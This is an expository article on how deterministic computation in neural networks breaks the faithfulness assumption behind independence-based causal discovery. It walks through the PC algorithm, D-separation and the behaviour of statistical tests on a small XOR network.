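# Deterministic computation in neural networks and the breakdown of independence-based causal discovery

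## Independence-based causal discovery and the network it is applied to

Causal discovery uses measurements of several variables to infer which of them influence which others. Experiments are the most direct way to find this out, but they are often expensive or impossible. Since around 1990, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have developed methods that need only passively collected data.

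Independence-based, or constraint-based, causal discovery is a family of methods that rely on conditional independence. Variables A and B are conditionally independent given C, written A ⟂ B | C, if learning B gives no further information about A to someone who already knows C. Here C may be one variable, a set of variables or the empty set. Different causal structures produce different patterns of independence in the data, and the methods infer the structure from the pattern.

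Much of the data for causal discovery comes from genetics and medicine, where every measured variable has some noise of its own. Each unit in a trained neural network, by contrast, computes one number, its activation, from the activations of earlier units without adding noise, so two runs on the same input produce the same activations. Researchers who study how trained networks reach their outputs have begun to learn causal graphs from these activations. Some of the variables in their data are therefore exact functions of others, a case the standard theory does not cover.

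### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write the equation for variable Xᵢ as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ for the noise. In a model of crop yield, the parents might be rainfall and fertiliser, with soil quality, pests and everything else unmeasured included in U. The function f is deterministic, so all the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms. The sign := marks an assignment, not an ordinary equation, because the variables on the right determine the one on the left. Rearranging the formula to put rainfall on the left would falsely imply that yield affects rainfall.

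The causal graph of the model has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The methods discussed here require a graph without cycles, so following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. Even with that restriction, five variables allow 29,281 graphs, and ten allow more than 4 × 10¹⁸.

A further assumption is that the noise terms are independent of one another. If two variables shared a hidden common cause, their noise terms would be dependent, so this assumption rules out such causes.

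### Reading independences off a graph

Most of the theory relies on three small patterns, two of which are the chain and the fork. In a chain (A → C → B), A influences B only through C. In a fork (A ← C → B), C causes both A and B. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of countries that eat more chocolate and also win more Nobel prizes, plausibly because wealth drives both. In both patterns, A and B are dependent but become independent given C.

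In a collider, A → C ← B, by contrast, A and B are independent, and conditioning on their common effect C makes them dependent. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults, and either one stops a car from starting. Among cars that do not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. Conditioning on something that C causes also makes A and B dependent, but more weakly.

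The rule of d-separation extends these patterns to graphs of any size. Take a path between A and B, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and a conditioning set S. The set blocks the path in either of two situations:

- some variable on the path that is not a collider there belongs to S;
- some collider on the path lies outside S, and so do all the variables downstream of it.

S d-separates A and B if it blocks every path between them.

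Two conditions connect the causal graph to the data. The first, the causal Markov condition, is that every d-separation in the graph implies an independence in the data distribution. Equivalently, each variable is independent, given its parents, of every variable it does not influence. A structural causal model with an acyclic graph and independent noise terms always satisfies this condition.

Faithfulness is the converse: every independence in the distribution is a d-separation in the graph. This one can fail. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, work through the textbook case, in which X influences Z both directly and by way of Y:

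Y = αX + ε₁, and Z = βY − αβX + ε₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = βε₁ + ε₂. The two influences of X on Z cancel, so X and Z are independent even though the graph has an arrow from X to Z. This happens only when the direct coefficient equals −αβ exactly. Deterministic relations also break faithfulness, but without requiring coefficients to match in this way.

Even when both conditions hold, independences alone do not always determine an arrow's direction. The chains A → C → B and A ← C ← B and the fork A ← C → B all imply A ⟂ B | C and no other independence. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent when they have the same skeleton (the same connections, ignoring arrowheads) and the same colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. An independence-based method can therefore return at most an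 equivalence class, which is usually drawn as a partly directed graph, with an arrowhead wherever all members of the class agree and a plain line wherever they differ.

### The PC algorithm

The most widely used method in the family is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. It first finds the skeleton and then adds directions to its edges.

PC finds the skeleton by testing whether each pair of variables is independent given some set of neighbours. Searching only neighbours is enough because, in an acyclic graph, if no arrow joins two variables, then the parents of one of them d-separate the pair, and parents are neighbours. This avoids most of the work of searching all subsets of the remaining variables, which with 20 variables would mean up to 262,144 subsets per pair. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo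 and Maathuis, 2012) sets out the procedure as follows.

1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test every pair for independence with nothing in the conditioning set, and delete the edge of each pair that passes.
3. For each pair still connected, test independence given one variable, which must currently be a neighbour of one of the two. Delete the edge if the test finds independence, and record the conditioning set that did it as the pair's separating set.
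4. Repeat with conditioning sets of two variables, then three, and so on, until no variable has enough neighbours left to fill a set of the next size.
5. Look at every triple A – C – B in which A and B are not themselves connected. If C is absent from the separating set of A and B, then C must be a collider, and the edges become A → C ← B.
6. Direct further edges where the other choice would create a cycle or a collider that step 5 ruled out.

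All causal direction in the output comes from the fifth step. This step follows from the three patterns, because if C had been the middle of a chain or fork, no set without C could have separated A from B.

Colombo and Maathuis restate the guarantee that Spirtes and his co-authors proved. If the distribution is faithful to an acyclic graph, and the answers to all independence questions are correct, PC returns exactly the equivalence class of that graph. Under these conditions, the working graph contains all the true edges at every stage, so the parents are always available as a conditioning set. After a single wrong deletion, the parents may no longer all be available. The deletion can remove a needed variable from a neighbour list and so leave a false edge elsewhere, and a wrong separating set can produce a wrong collider in step 5.

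In practice the answers about independence come from statistical tests on a finite sample, and some are wrong. The order in which the program handles the variables can then change the result, because the original PC algorithm updates the neighbour lists after each deletion. Colombo and Maathuis give an example with five variables, A to E. In the true graph, A ⟂ B, and B ⟂ D given {A, C}. Suppose the tests find both of these independences but also wrongly find that C ⟂ D given {A, E}. If the program reaches the pair D, B first, it deletes the edge B – D correctly and the edge C – D by mistake. If it reaches C, D first, the mistaken deletion removes C from the neighbours of D. Neither B nor D then has both A and C as neighbours, so the program never runs the test that would separate B from D, and the false edge B – D stays.

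The effect can be large. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast organisms, using 25 random orderings of the same data. Each run produced roughly 5,000 edges, of which about 1,500 appeared in every run and about 2,000 in at most half of the runs.

Their remedy, PC-stable, freezes the neighbour lists at the start of each round of tests and applies deletions to them only when the size of the conditioning sets increases by one. In the five-variable example, PC-stable removes both B – D and C – D under every ordering. It still makes the mistake about C and D, but that mistake no longer causes others within the round. PC-stable requires more computation because longer neighbour lists mean more tests, as *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) points out. According to *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021), most recent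 implementations follow the stable version.

The two versions give the same answer when faithfulness holds and the tests are perfect, so for ordinary data the choice between them matters only because of sampling error. Without faithfulness, there is no proof that they agree, so on a neural network the choice can matter even when every test is correct.

### A feed-forward network as a structural causal model

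In a feed-forward network, each unit after the input layer computes its activation from the previous layer. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, prove in a few lines that such a network can be written as a structural causal model. The network's own formulas are the structural equations, and random terms appear only in the equations of the input units. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network the same way, as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), with the input X as the only random quantity.

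Unlike the general equation Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), the equations inside the network have no noise term Uᵢ. Activations vary across a dataset only because the inputs vary, so fixing the input fixes everything downstream. Equivalently, each internal noise term is a constant. A constant is independent of every other variable, so as long as the inputs are independent of one another, the model still meets the assumption of independent noise and the causal Markov condition still holds. PC's guarantee also requires faithfulness, which the model does not ensure.

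Real inputs are seldom independent. For example, neighbouring pixels of a photograph resemble each other because the same scene produced both. Chattopadhyay and colleagues model this dependence with hidden common causes of the input units. This complicates the input layer, but the later layers are still deterministic.

The claim that a network has no internal randomness has exceptions. Dropout, a training technique, sets randomly chosen activations to zero on each pass. Users normally switch it off after training, but if they leave it on, the units it affects receive their own random terms. Language models are another case. They output probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the usual procedure draws one token at random and appends it to the input for the next pass. This introduces randomness between passes, but within each pass the activations remain exact functions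 of the input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss a related case, recurrent networks whose output at one time step becomes the input at the next, and note that the inputs can then no longer be treated as causally unrelated.

### Why run discovery on a network whose wiring is known

An engineer who has the network's weights can write down its causal graph without estimating it from data, but this graph is nearly useless as an explanation. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives an arrow from every unit in the previous layer. GPT-2 Medium, a small language model by current standards, represents each token by 1,024 numbers at each of its 24 layers, and one fully connected step between two layers of that width has 1,048,576 arrows. Most of them may matter little for any given behaviour, and the graph does not show which ones matter.

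PC also becomes impractical on dense graphs because, as Averin and colleagues note, its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the largest number of neighbours any variable has. Two units in the same fully connected layer share all their parents, and only the entire previous layer can d-separate them. At GPT-2 Medium's width, the test must condition on 1,024 variables. For this reason, people rarely want to run PC on the raw units of a large network.

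The variables of interest are more often learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents a layer's activations using a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any one input. The hope is that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The original network has no explicit connections between these features, so their causal graph cannot be read from its architecture. The same is true of coarser quantities that many units represent jointly, such as whether a sentence is negated or which language it is in.

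In a recent example, *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 256 features on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. They kept the 64 most frequently active features and fitted an acyclic graph to them for each of three sets of reasoning questions. The graphs had 226 to 260 arrows. The researchers fitted them using a linear model with a penalty on cycles rather than independence tests, but their aim was the same as PC's.

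Their evidence for the graphs is weaker than it looks. They report that switching off the features with the most outgoing arrows changes other features about 5.7 times as much as switching off random ones. But they computed those changes inside the fitted linear model and did not rerun GPT-2, so the figure describes only the graph. The arrows also cannot represent steps of the network's computation, because all 64 features come from the same layer, and features in the same layer cannot influence each other within one pass.

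*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids both problems. It builds a graph of features selected from several layers, each of which has 16,384, and checks the graph by setting groups of features to zero during a real pass through the network and measuring how much the next-token predictions change. Anyone with access to the network can overwrite activations in this way, either in place of independence tests or to check their results.

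### The XOR network

A network small enough to work out by hand makes it possible to compare methods on equal terms, since the right answer is available in full. The one used here computes XOR ("exclusive or"), the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. It has five variables:

- X1 and X2, the input bits, independent of each other and each equal to 1 with probability 0.4;
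- H1 = ReLU(X1 + X2);
- H2 = ReLU(X1 + X2 − 1);
- Y = H1 − 2·H2.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common simple nonlinear function in neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. H1 counts the ones among the inputs, and H2 detects when both inputs are 1. The output subtracts H2 twice so that it is zero in that case.

| X1 | X2 | Probability | H1 | H2 | Y |
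|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These four rows are the whole distribution. No other combination of the five values ever occurs, however many inputs one samples.

Using a probability of 0.4 makes the dependence between X1 and Y visible. With fair bits, Y would equal 1 half the time whether X1 was 0 or 1, and the input would look unrelated to the output by numerical coincidence, much like the cancelling paths above. With 0.4, Y equals 1 with probability 0.4 when X1 is 0 and 0.6 when X1 is 1, so any remaining failures have some other cause.

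The formulas give six true edges:

```
X1 → H1      X2 → H1      H1 → Y
X1 → H2      X2 → H2      H2 → Y
```

Five variables form ten pairs, so four pairs have no edge, and each of them has a smallest d-separating set.

| Pair without an edge | Smallest set that d-separates it |
|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | the empty set |
| H1 and H2 | {X1, X2} |
| X1 and Y | {H1, H2} |
| X2 and Y | {H1, H2} |

The actual network has this graph, but H1, H2 and Y have no noise terms of their own. If they did, and the distribution were faithful to the graph, PC would delete X1 – X2 in the first round, nothing with one conditioning variable, and the other three false edges with two, leaving the six true edges. Because the separating set of X1 and X2 is empty, PC would identify H1 and H2 as colliders between them. It would also identify Y as a collider, because the separating set of H1 and H2 does not contain Y.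 These three colliders direct all six edges, so PC would return the correct graph out of the 29,281 candidates.

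## How determined variables create independences that the graph does not show

A set of variables S determines a variable X if X is an exact function of S on every input that can occur. X is then a determined variable. In the XOR network, the two inputs determine H1, H2 and Y. Determined variables create conditional independences that the causal graph does not show, as an example with three variables demonstrates.

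In a chain X → Y → Z where Y = f(X) has no noise and Z has some noise of its own, the graph implies one independence, X ⟂ Z | Y. The data contain another, Y ⟂ Z | X, even though Y is a direct cause of Z. This holds because Y is constant once X is known, and a constant is independent of everything.

Suppose X is an exam mark, Y records whether the mark reaches the pass line of 50, and Z records whether the candidate wins a college place in a lottery that favours those who passed. Everyone who scored 63 passed, so we cannot compare them with failed candidates who had the same mark to see whether passing affects the chance of winning a place. The same problem arises at every other mark, because candidates with the same mark either all pass or all fail.

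Given correct answers about independence, the PC algorithm deletes X – Z because X and Z are independent given Y, and deletes Y – Z because Y and Z are independent given X. Only X – Y remains. This graph is missing an edge, and it violates the causal Markov condition because it falsely implies that Z is independent of X and Y. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same chain to show why constraint-based methods have trouble with determinism. *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm* (Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues, 2014) states that faithfulness fails whenever a determined variable has an effect of its own in the graph. It can also fail when the determined variable has no effects. In a chain W → X → Y where Y is a one-to-one function of X, knowing Y fixes X, so W ⟂ X | Y.

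Y ⟂ Z | X holds for every function f, unlike an independence that comes from cancelling paths. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) lists cancelling paths, deterministic functions and XOR relations as separate violations of faithfulness. Its XOR violation is a noisy version of the fair-bit coincidence. The XOR network avoids that coincidence by using a probability of 0.4.

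Marx and colleagues also cite a proof that, in discrete and linear-Gaussian systems, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range almost never violate it. The result does not make violations unlikely in a network without noise, because once a unit's parents are known, each possible value of the unit has probability 0 or 1. This places the network among the exceptional cases by construction.

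### Glymour's two conditions

Clark Glymour, the co-author of PC, argued in 2007 that determinism can break faithfulness in only two ways. Suppose two variables V and W are independent given S, although S does not d-separate them. As Li and colleagues restate Glymour's claim, if determinism is responsible, then at least one of the following is true:

- S determines V or W;
- S determines some other set S′, and S′ d-separates V and W.

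In the chain above, {X} determines Y, one of the pair. This kind of independence can hold between a direct cause and its effect, so it can make PC delete a true edge.

Li and colleagues illustrate a determined separator with four variables. A determines B, and B is a common cause of C and D. The graph implies C ⟂ D | B. Because A fixes the value of B, C ⟂ D | A also holds, although A does not d-separate C and D. PC is right to disconnect C and D, since the graph has no edge between them, but it may record {A} as their separating set instead of {B}, which can produce a wrong collider.

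In this example PC does not infer a wrong collider, because A also separates B from C and B from D, and PC removes those true edges first. With exact independences, PC-stable keeps only A – B. The original PC algorithm, with the variables in alphabetical order, keeps A – B and the false edge C – D. It deletes A – C, A – D, B – C and B – D before it reaches the pair C, D. By then neither C nor D has any other neighbour to condition on, so the test that would separate them never runs.

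The condition about S′ identifies where an extra independence may occur but does not guarantee one. Every set determines the empty set, so if V and W are independent to begin with, the condition holds for any S. But S might contain a noisy common effect of V and W, and conditioning on it would then make them dependent. A stricter test that does guarantee independence adds to S every variable that S determines, then checks whether the enlarged set d-separates V and W. The added variables carry no new information, so conditioning on the enlarged set is the same as conditioning on S. If the enlarged set d-separates V and W, they are therefore independent given S.

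### D-separation

Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published a graphical rule of this kind in 1990 as D-separation, with a capital D. An earlier version, called ID-separation, appears in Geiger and Pearl (2013), *On the Logic of Causal Models*, which dates from 1988 and went online in 2013.

The rule needs to know the graph and which variables have no noise. It works as follows.

1. Start with the conditioning set S.
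2. Add every noise-free variable whose parents are all in the set already.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.
4. V and W are D-separated given S if the enlarged set d-separates them. A path also counts as blocked if V or W itself belongs to the enlarged set.

*Bayes-Ball* (2013) uses the same construction and calls the added variables "effectively observed". In its example, two coin tosses decide whether a player wins a prize, so anyone who has seen both results also knows whether the player won.

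In their original version of the rule, Geiger, Verma and Pearl left the conditioning set unchanged and added two ways to block a path: a determined variable at either end, or a determined fork along it. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, proves that this version is equivalent to the one that enlarges the conditioning set. The proof reduces questions about D-separation to questions about ordinary d-separation, which has a much larger theory.

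D-separation finds the independences that d-separation missed in both earlier examples. In the chain, the conditioning set {X} grows to {X, Y}, which contains one end of the path Y → Z, so Y and Z are D-separated given X. In the four-variable example, {A} grows to {A, B}, and B d-separates C and D. In the XOR network, {X1, X2} grows to include all five variables, so every pair is D-separated given the two inputs. This is correct because the inputs determine every other variable in the network.

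Geiger and Pearl report that the rule is sound and complete relative to a list of independence statements, one for each variable. In an ordinary causal graph, the statement is that the variable is independent of everything that precedes it, given its parents. For a noise-free variable, they strengthen the statement so that, given its parents, the variable is independent of all other variables, including its own effects. D-separation finds every independence that follows from this list and no others. The strengthened statements specify only that the variable is some function of its parents, not which function.

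The rule also assumes that the graph is known, whereas a discovery algorithm has to infer the graph from independences. Mabrouk and colleagues conclude that replacing d-separation with D-separation does not make learning the graph any easier. In their example, D = f(A, C) and B ⟂ D | {A, C} holds in the data. B and D may have no edge between them, but the independence would hold even if they did, because A and C determine D.

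### Independences that depend on the weights

The XOR network contains determined variables that D-separation cannot find. When H1 is 0, 1 or 2, H2 is 0, 0 or 1 and Y is 0, 1 or 0, respectively. H1 alone therefore determines both H2 and Y, so H2 ⟂ Y | H1, although the network has an arrow from H2 to Y. D-separation misses this independence because its rule adds no variables to {H1}, which contains neither of H2's parents, X1 and X2.

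No rule that uses only the graph and the list of noise-free variables could do better. Suppose the weight of X1 in H2 were 2 instead of 1, so that H2 = ReLU(2·X1 + X2 − 1). The graph would be the same, and H1, H2 and Y would still have no noise. But of the two inputs where H1 = 1, one would now produce H2 = 0 and Y = 1, and the other H2 = 1 and Y = −1, so H2 and Y would be dependent given H1. A rule that declared them independent given H1 in the original network would do the same for this one and be wrong.

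Other relations are missed because they run against the arrows. For example, X2 can be found by subtraction from X1 and H1. The smallest determining sets in the XOR network are as follows, leaving out those that differ only by swapping X1 and X2.

| Set | What it determines | Does D-separation find it? |
|---|---|---|
| {X1, X2} | H1, H2 and Y | yes |
| {H1} | H2 and Y | no |
| {X1, H1} | X2, and so everything | no |
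| {X1, Y} | X2, and so everything | no |
| {H2, Y} | H1 | no |

The relation in the fourth row holds because Y equals 1 exactly when the two inputs differ, so X1 and Y together reveal X2.

Someone who knew all these relations could replace step 2 by adding to S every variable that S actually determines. The rule would then reproduce every independence between two variables of the XOR network, under every conditioning set. Glymour's claim therefore holds for this network, because its determined variables account for all the independences that d-separation misses. Li and colleagues describe Glymour's condition as equivalent to the completeness of D-separation. This is true only if D-separation may use the full list of relations, since Glymour's conditions cover any determined variable, including those that don't follow from the arrows. The full list depends on the weights and on which inputs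 occur, so it cannot be derived from the graph.

### Why no other graph fits

The network's wiring is not faithful to its activations, and *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general no other graph is either. If one were, PC would return that graph's equivalence class, which could still be a useful summary of the data. The paper also proposes a replacement for causal graphs, but the proof does not depend on it.

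The proof uses the intersection property, which d-separation always satisfies. If Y d-separates Z from X, and X d-separates Z from Y, then the empty set d-separates Z from both X and Y. Otherwise, some path from Z to X or Y would be open with nothing in the conditioning set. The part of that path up to whichever of the two it reaches first, say X, would also be open and would not pass through Y. Conditioning on a variable that is not on a path cannot block it, so Y would not d-separate Z from X, which contradicts the assumption.

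Now let X be a list of numbers (X1, …, Xn), let Y be their mean, and let Z = Y + N, where N is independent noise. The argument has four steps.

1. X ⟂ Z | Y, because the numbers affect Z only through their mean.
2. Y ⟂ Z | X, because the numbers fix the mean.
3. Suppose some graph satisfies both the causal Markov condition and faithfulness. By faithfulness, the two independences are d-separations in that graph. By intersection, the empty set d-separates Z from X and Y.
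4. By the Markov condition, Z is then independent of X and Y. But Z is the mean plus noise, so it depends on Y. No such graph exists.

Intersection always holds for graphs, but it can fail for probability distributions. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) states it for strictly positive distributions, in which every combination of values has nonzero probability. A distribution with determined variables does not meet this condition. As Mabrouk and colleagues point out, if Y = f(X), then any combination in which Y differs from f(X) has probability zero. In the example, each list of numbers occurs with only one mean. For continuous variables, the corresponding requirement is a strictly positive joint density, and *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) notes that intersection can fail when a distribution has no joint density.

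The proof uses nothing specific to means. The chain X → Y → Z satisfies the same two independences, so no graph is faithful to it either. In the XOR network, the pair (X1, X2) corresponds to the list, H1 to the mean, and the output Y to Z. The two inputs determine H1, and H1 determines the output, so both independences hold, although the output is not independent of H1. PC's guarantee therefore cannot apply to the XOR network, whichever graph is the target.

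The definition of D-separation does not support Garrabrant and colleagues' remark that even D-separation "does not cover this case". In the graph X → Y → Z, where Y is the noise-free mean, the conditioning set {X} expands to {X, Y} because X determines Y. Y is one end of the path Y → Z, so the path is blocked, and D-separation correctly gives Y ⟂ Z | X. The remark would be right if only interior variables could block a path, since Y → Z has none. But Geiger and Pearl require that no node on an open path be determined, and Mooij explicitly includes the end nodes. The proof does not apply to D-separation because D-separation does not satisfy intersection.

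Garrabrant and colleagues also make the broader, correct claim that variables can be independent without being D-separated. In the XOR network, for example, H2 and Y are independent given H1 but not D-separated by it.

### PC on the XOR network, test by test

The XOR network has only four possible rows, so we can calculate every independence exactly and see what PC returns without statistical errors. PC-stable, the version that updates its neighbour lists only between rounds, makes the following deletions.

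| Pair | True edge? | PC-stable deletes it given | Why the pair is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 – X2 | no | nothing | the inputs are independent |
| X1 – H2 | yes | H1 | H1 determines H2 |
| X2 – H2 | yes | H1 | H1 determines H2 |
| H2 – Y | yes | H1 | H1 determines H2 and Y |
| X1 – Y | no | H1 | H1 determines Y |
| X2 – Y | no | H1 | H1 determines Y |
| X1 – H1 | yes | X2 and Y | X2 and Y determine X1 and H1 |
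| X2 – H1 | yes | X1 and Y | X1 and Y determine X2 and H1 |
| H1 – H2 | no | X1 and X2 | X1 and X2 d-separate the pair |
| H1 – Y | yes | X1 and X2 | X1 and X2 determine H1 and Y |

In the first round, with nothing in the conditioning set, only the inputs are independent of each other, and nine edges remain.

The second round conditions on one variable at a time and deletes five edges, each because H1 separates its endpoints. Two of these deletions are correct, but the other three remove every true edge of H2. The four edges at H1 survive because no single variable separates H1 from any other. For example, given Y = 0, the inputs are either both 0 or both 1. X1 and H1 then rise and fall together, so Y does not separate them. The working graph is now a star, with H1 connected to each of the other four variables.

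In the third round, PC-stable conditions on pairs of variables from the neighbours of H1. Each of the four remaining edges has a pair of neighbours that separates its ends, so PC-stable deletes all four. It has now deleted all six true edges, although every judgement it made about independence was correct. It returns an empty graph, which implies that the five variables are all independent of one another.

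The particular weights cause most of this damage. If the only independences in the data were those that D-separation finds, PC-stable would delete nothing in the second round. In the third, it would delete H1 – Y and H2 – Y when conditioning on the inputs, along with the false edges H1 – H2, X1 – Y and X2 – Y. It would keep all four edges from the inputs to H1 and H2 and direct them correctly, leaving only Y disconnected.

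The original version of PC applies each deletion immediately. With the variables in the order X1, X2, H1, H2, Y, the first two rounds again produce the star, but the third round goes differently.

1. PC tests X1 – H1 and deletes it, because X2 and Y separate the pair.
2. PC tests X2 – H1. The other neighbours of H1 are now H2 and Y, which determine H1, so PC deletes this edge too.
3. PC turns to H1 – H2. Apart from H2, the only neighbour H1 has left is Y, which is too few for a conditioning set of two, so the edge stays.
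4. H1 – Y stays for the same reason.

The result is H2 – H1 – Y, with both inputs isolated. Only the H1 – Y edge is in the true graph; the H1 – H2 edge is false. PC adds no arrowheads because H1 is in the separating set of H2 and Y and so cannot be a collider.

If the order is reversed, PC tests H1 – Y and H1 – H2 first and deletes both after conditioning on X1 and X2. It keeps X1 – H1 and X2 – H1 and, because X1 and X2 are marginally independent, correctly directs them as X1 → H1 ← X2. The original version of PC always leaves exactly two of the four edges at H1, and the order determines which two. The deletions stop only because H1 has too few neighbours left to condition on. PC-stable removes this dependence on the order, but on this network it does so by deleting every edge.

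### From four inputs to a finite set of prompts

H1 has the same value on two of the four inputs because X1 and X2 have equal weights. Training rarely produces exactly equal weights. If the weight of X1 in H1 were 1.1 instead of 1, H1 would be 0, 1, 1.1 and 2.1 on the four inputs. Each input would then give H1 a different value, so H1 would determine every other variable, including X1 and X2.

In large networks, the real-valued activation of one unit usually determines the activations of the others across the recorded prompts. Suppose a researcher runs a language model on 10,000 prompts and records 50 units, each of which outputs a different number on every prompt. The value of any one unit then identifies the prompt, which determines the other 49 activations. Any two units are therefore independent given any third, whatever the network computes and however its units are connected.

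When PC conditions on nothing, all 1,225 pairs of units are dependent, because each unit determines every other, so PC deletes no edges in its first round. In the second round, where it conditions on one other unit, PC-stable deletes every edge. The original version deletes 1,224 and leaves the edge between the last two units in the data file, because neither has another neighbour to condition on when PC reaches that pair. Which edge survives therefore depends on the order of the columns and not on the network.

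Researchers sometimes add a variable of this kind on purpose. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) combines datasets from several sources, such as river catchments at different altitudes, and includes a variable that labels the dataset. Altitude is constant within each dataset, so the label determines it. Günther and colleagues warn that the label is not a causal variable, and they omit its links to observed quantities such as altitude from their graph because those links are always present and carry no information. An activation that takes a different value on every prompt labels the prompt in the same way, but it enters the analysis as an ordinary variable.

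Collecting more prompts does not remove the problem. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible prompts, so the argument applies to the whole population of prompts as well as to a sample, provided that a unit takes a different value on every prompt. If the unit's value is stored in 16 bits, it can take at most 65,536 values, so some must repeat on a larger set of prompts. But two such units together have more than four billion possible combinations of values, so a slightly larger conditioning set can still identify the prompt.

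Units that are often exactly zero are a more important exception. A ReLU unit may output zero on a large share of prompts, and a sparse autoencoder feature is zero on most of them. When such a unit is zero, many prompts remain possible, and the other units can vary among them. In the XOR network, H2 is zero on three of the four inputs and determines nothing on its own, though H2 and Y together determine H1. So for sparse features, the extra independences tend to appear only when PC conditions on several features together. All of these independences are exact, and a statistical test that estimates them from a sample may give a different result.

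## What the statistical tests report on noiseless activations

PC software works from a sample, not from exact probabilities. For each pair of variables and each conditioning set, it computes a statistic that should be close to zero if the pair is independent given that set. It then computes a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large under independence. PC keeps the edge if the p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05 or 0.01, and deletes it otherwise. Finding dependence where there is none is a type I error, and missing a real dependence is a type II error.

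Most of these statistics rely on the variation left in each variable once the conditioning set is known. A variable that the conditioning set fully determines has no variation left, so the result, depending on the test, is zero divided by zero, a statistic of exactly zero, or a measurement of the test's own fitting error.

### Partial correlation

To compute the partial correlation of A and B given S, one predicts A and B from S as well as a linear formula can, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what is left. The leftovers are the residuals. With one conditioning variable C, the partial correlation is

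r(A, B | C) = (r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

The Fisher z test transforms the partial correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) and compares √(n − |S| − 3) · |z| with a normal distribution, where n is the sample size and |S| the number of conditioning variables. Averin and colleagues describe the test as the fastest in common use and the default in most pipelines for continuous data. Zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence if the variables are jointly Gaussian, but not in general.

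Suppose C determines A linearly, say A = 3C + 1. Then r_AC = 1 and r_AB = r_BC, so the numerator and the denominator are both zero. With larger conditioning sets, the program needs the inverse of a covariance matrix, and an exact linear relation makes that matrix singular, which means that it has no inverse. Programs deal with this in different ways:

- The Python package causal-learn stops. In a discussion on GitHub, a user who ran PC on a fork of exactly proportional variables received the error "Data correlation matrix is singular". The package's routine for data with missing values instead moves a correlation of 1 to just below 1, as the code in another GitHub report shows, and this keeps the edge.
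- The R package pcalg replaces an undefined result with 0 when there is one conditioning variable, and this deletes the edge. For larger sets, according to R Documentation's *Compute Partial Correlations*, it uses the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.
- The program Tetrad adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which makes it invertible. Tetrad's *Fisher Z Test* gives the default as 10⁻⁸.

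Rounding may also turn a correlation of 1 into 0.9999999999999998, in which case the program divides one rounding error by another.

The XOR network has two exact linear relations. Y = H1 − 2·H2 by definition, and H1 = X1 + X2 on all four inputs because the sum is never negative. Regressing H1 on X1 and X2 therefore leaves no residual. The network's exact correlations give the following partial correlations for two pairs that include H1.

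| Treatment of the singular case | H1 and H2 (no true edge) | H1 and Y (true edge) | PC's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 0/0 with 0 | 0 | 0 | deletes both |
| Add 10⁻⁸ to the diagonal | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | deletes both |
| Pseudoinverse | 0.76 | 0.28 | keeps both |

The pseudoinverse values equal the ordinary correlations of these pairs, as if the program had not conditioned on the inputs. The pseudoinverse also gives wrong values for partial correlations that are well defined. Given X2 and H2, the residuals of X1 and H1 are identical, so their partial correlation is 1, but the pseudoinverse gives −0.61.

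These differences carry over to the graph. With a large sample, PC-stable with Fisher z first deletes X1 – X2. It then deletes X1 – H2, X2 – H2, X1 – Y and X2 – Y, because all four partial correlations given H1 are zero. Five edges remain: the four at H1, and H2 – Y. For each edge at H1, one of the next conditioning sets determines H1 linearly. With the constant on the diagonal, PC-stable deletes all four of these edges and returns only H2 – Y. With the pseudoinverse, the same algorithm and test, run on the same data, keep all five edges, of which four are true and H1 – H2 is false.

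### A linear test on a nonlinear unit

When PC had exact answers about independence, it deleted the edge H2 – Y because H1 determines both variables. The linear test keeps this edge because it computes a partial correlation of −1 given H1, the strongest possible dependence, even though both variables are constant once H1 is fixed.

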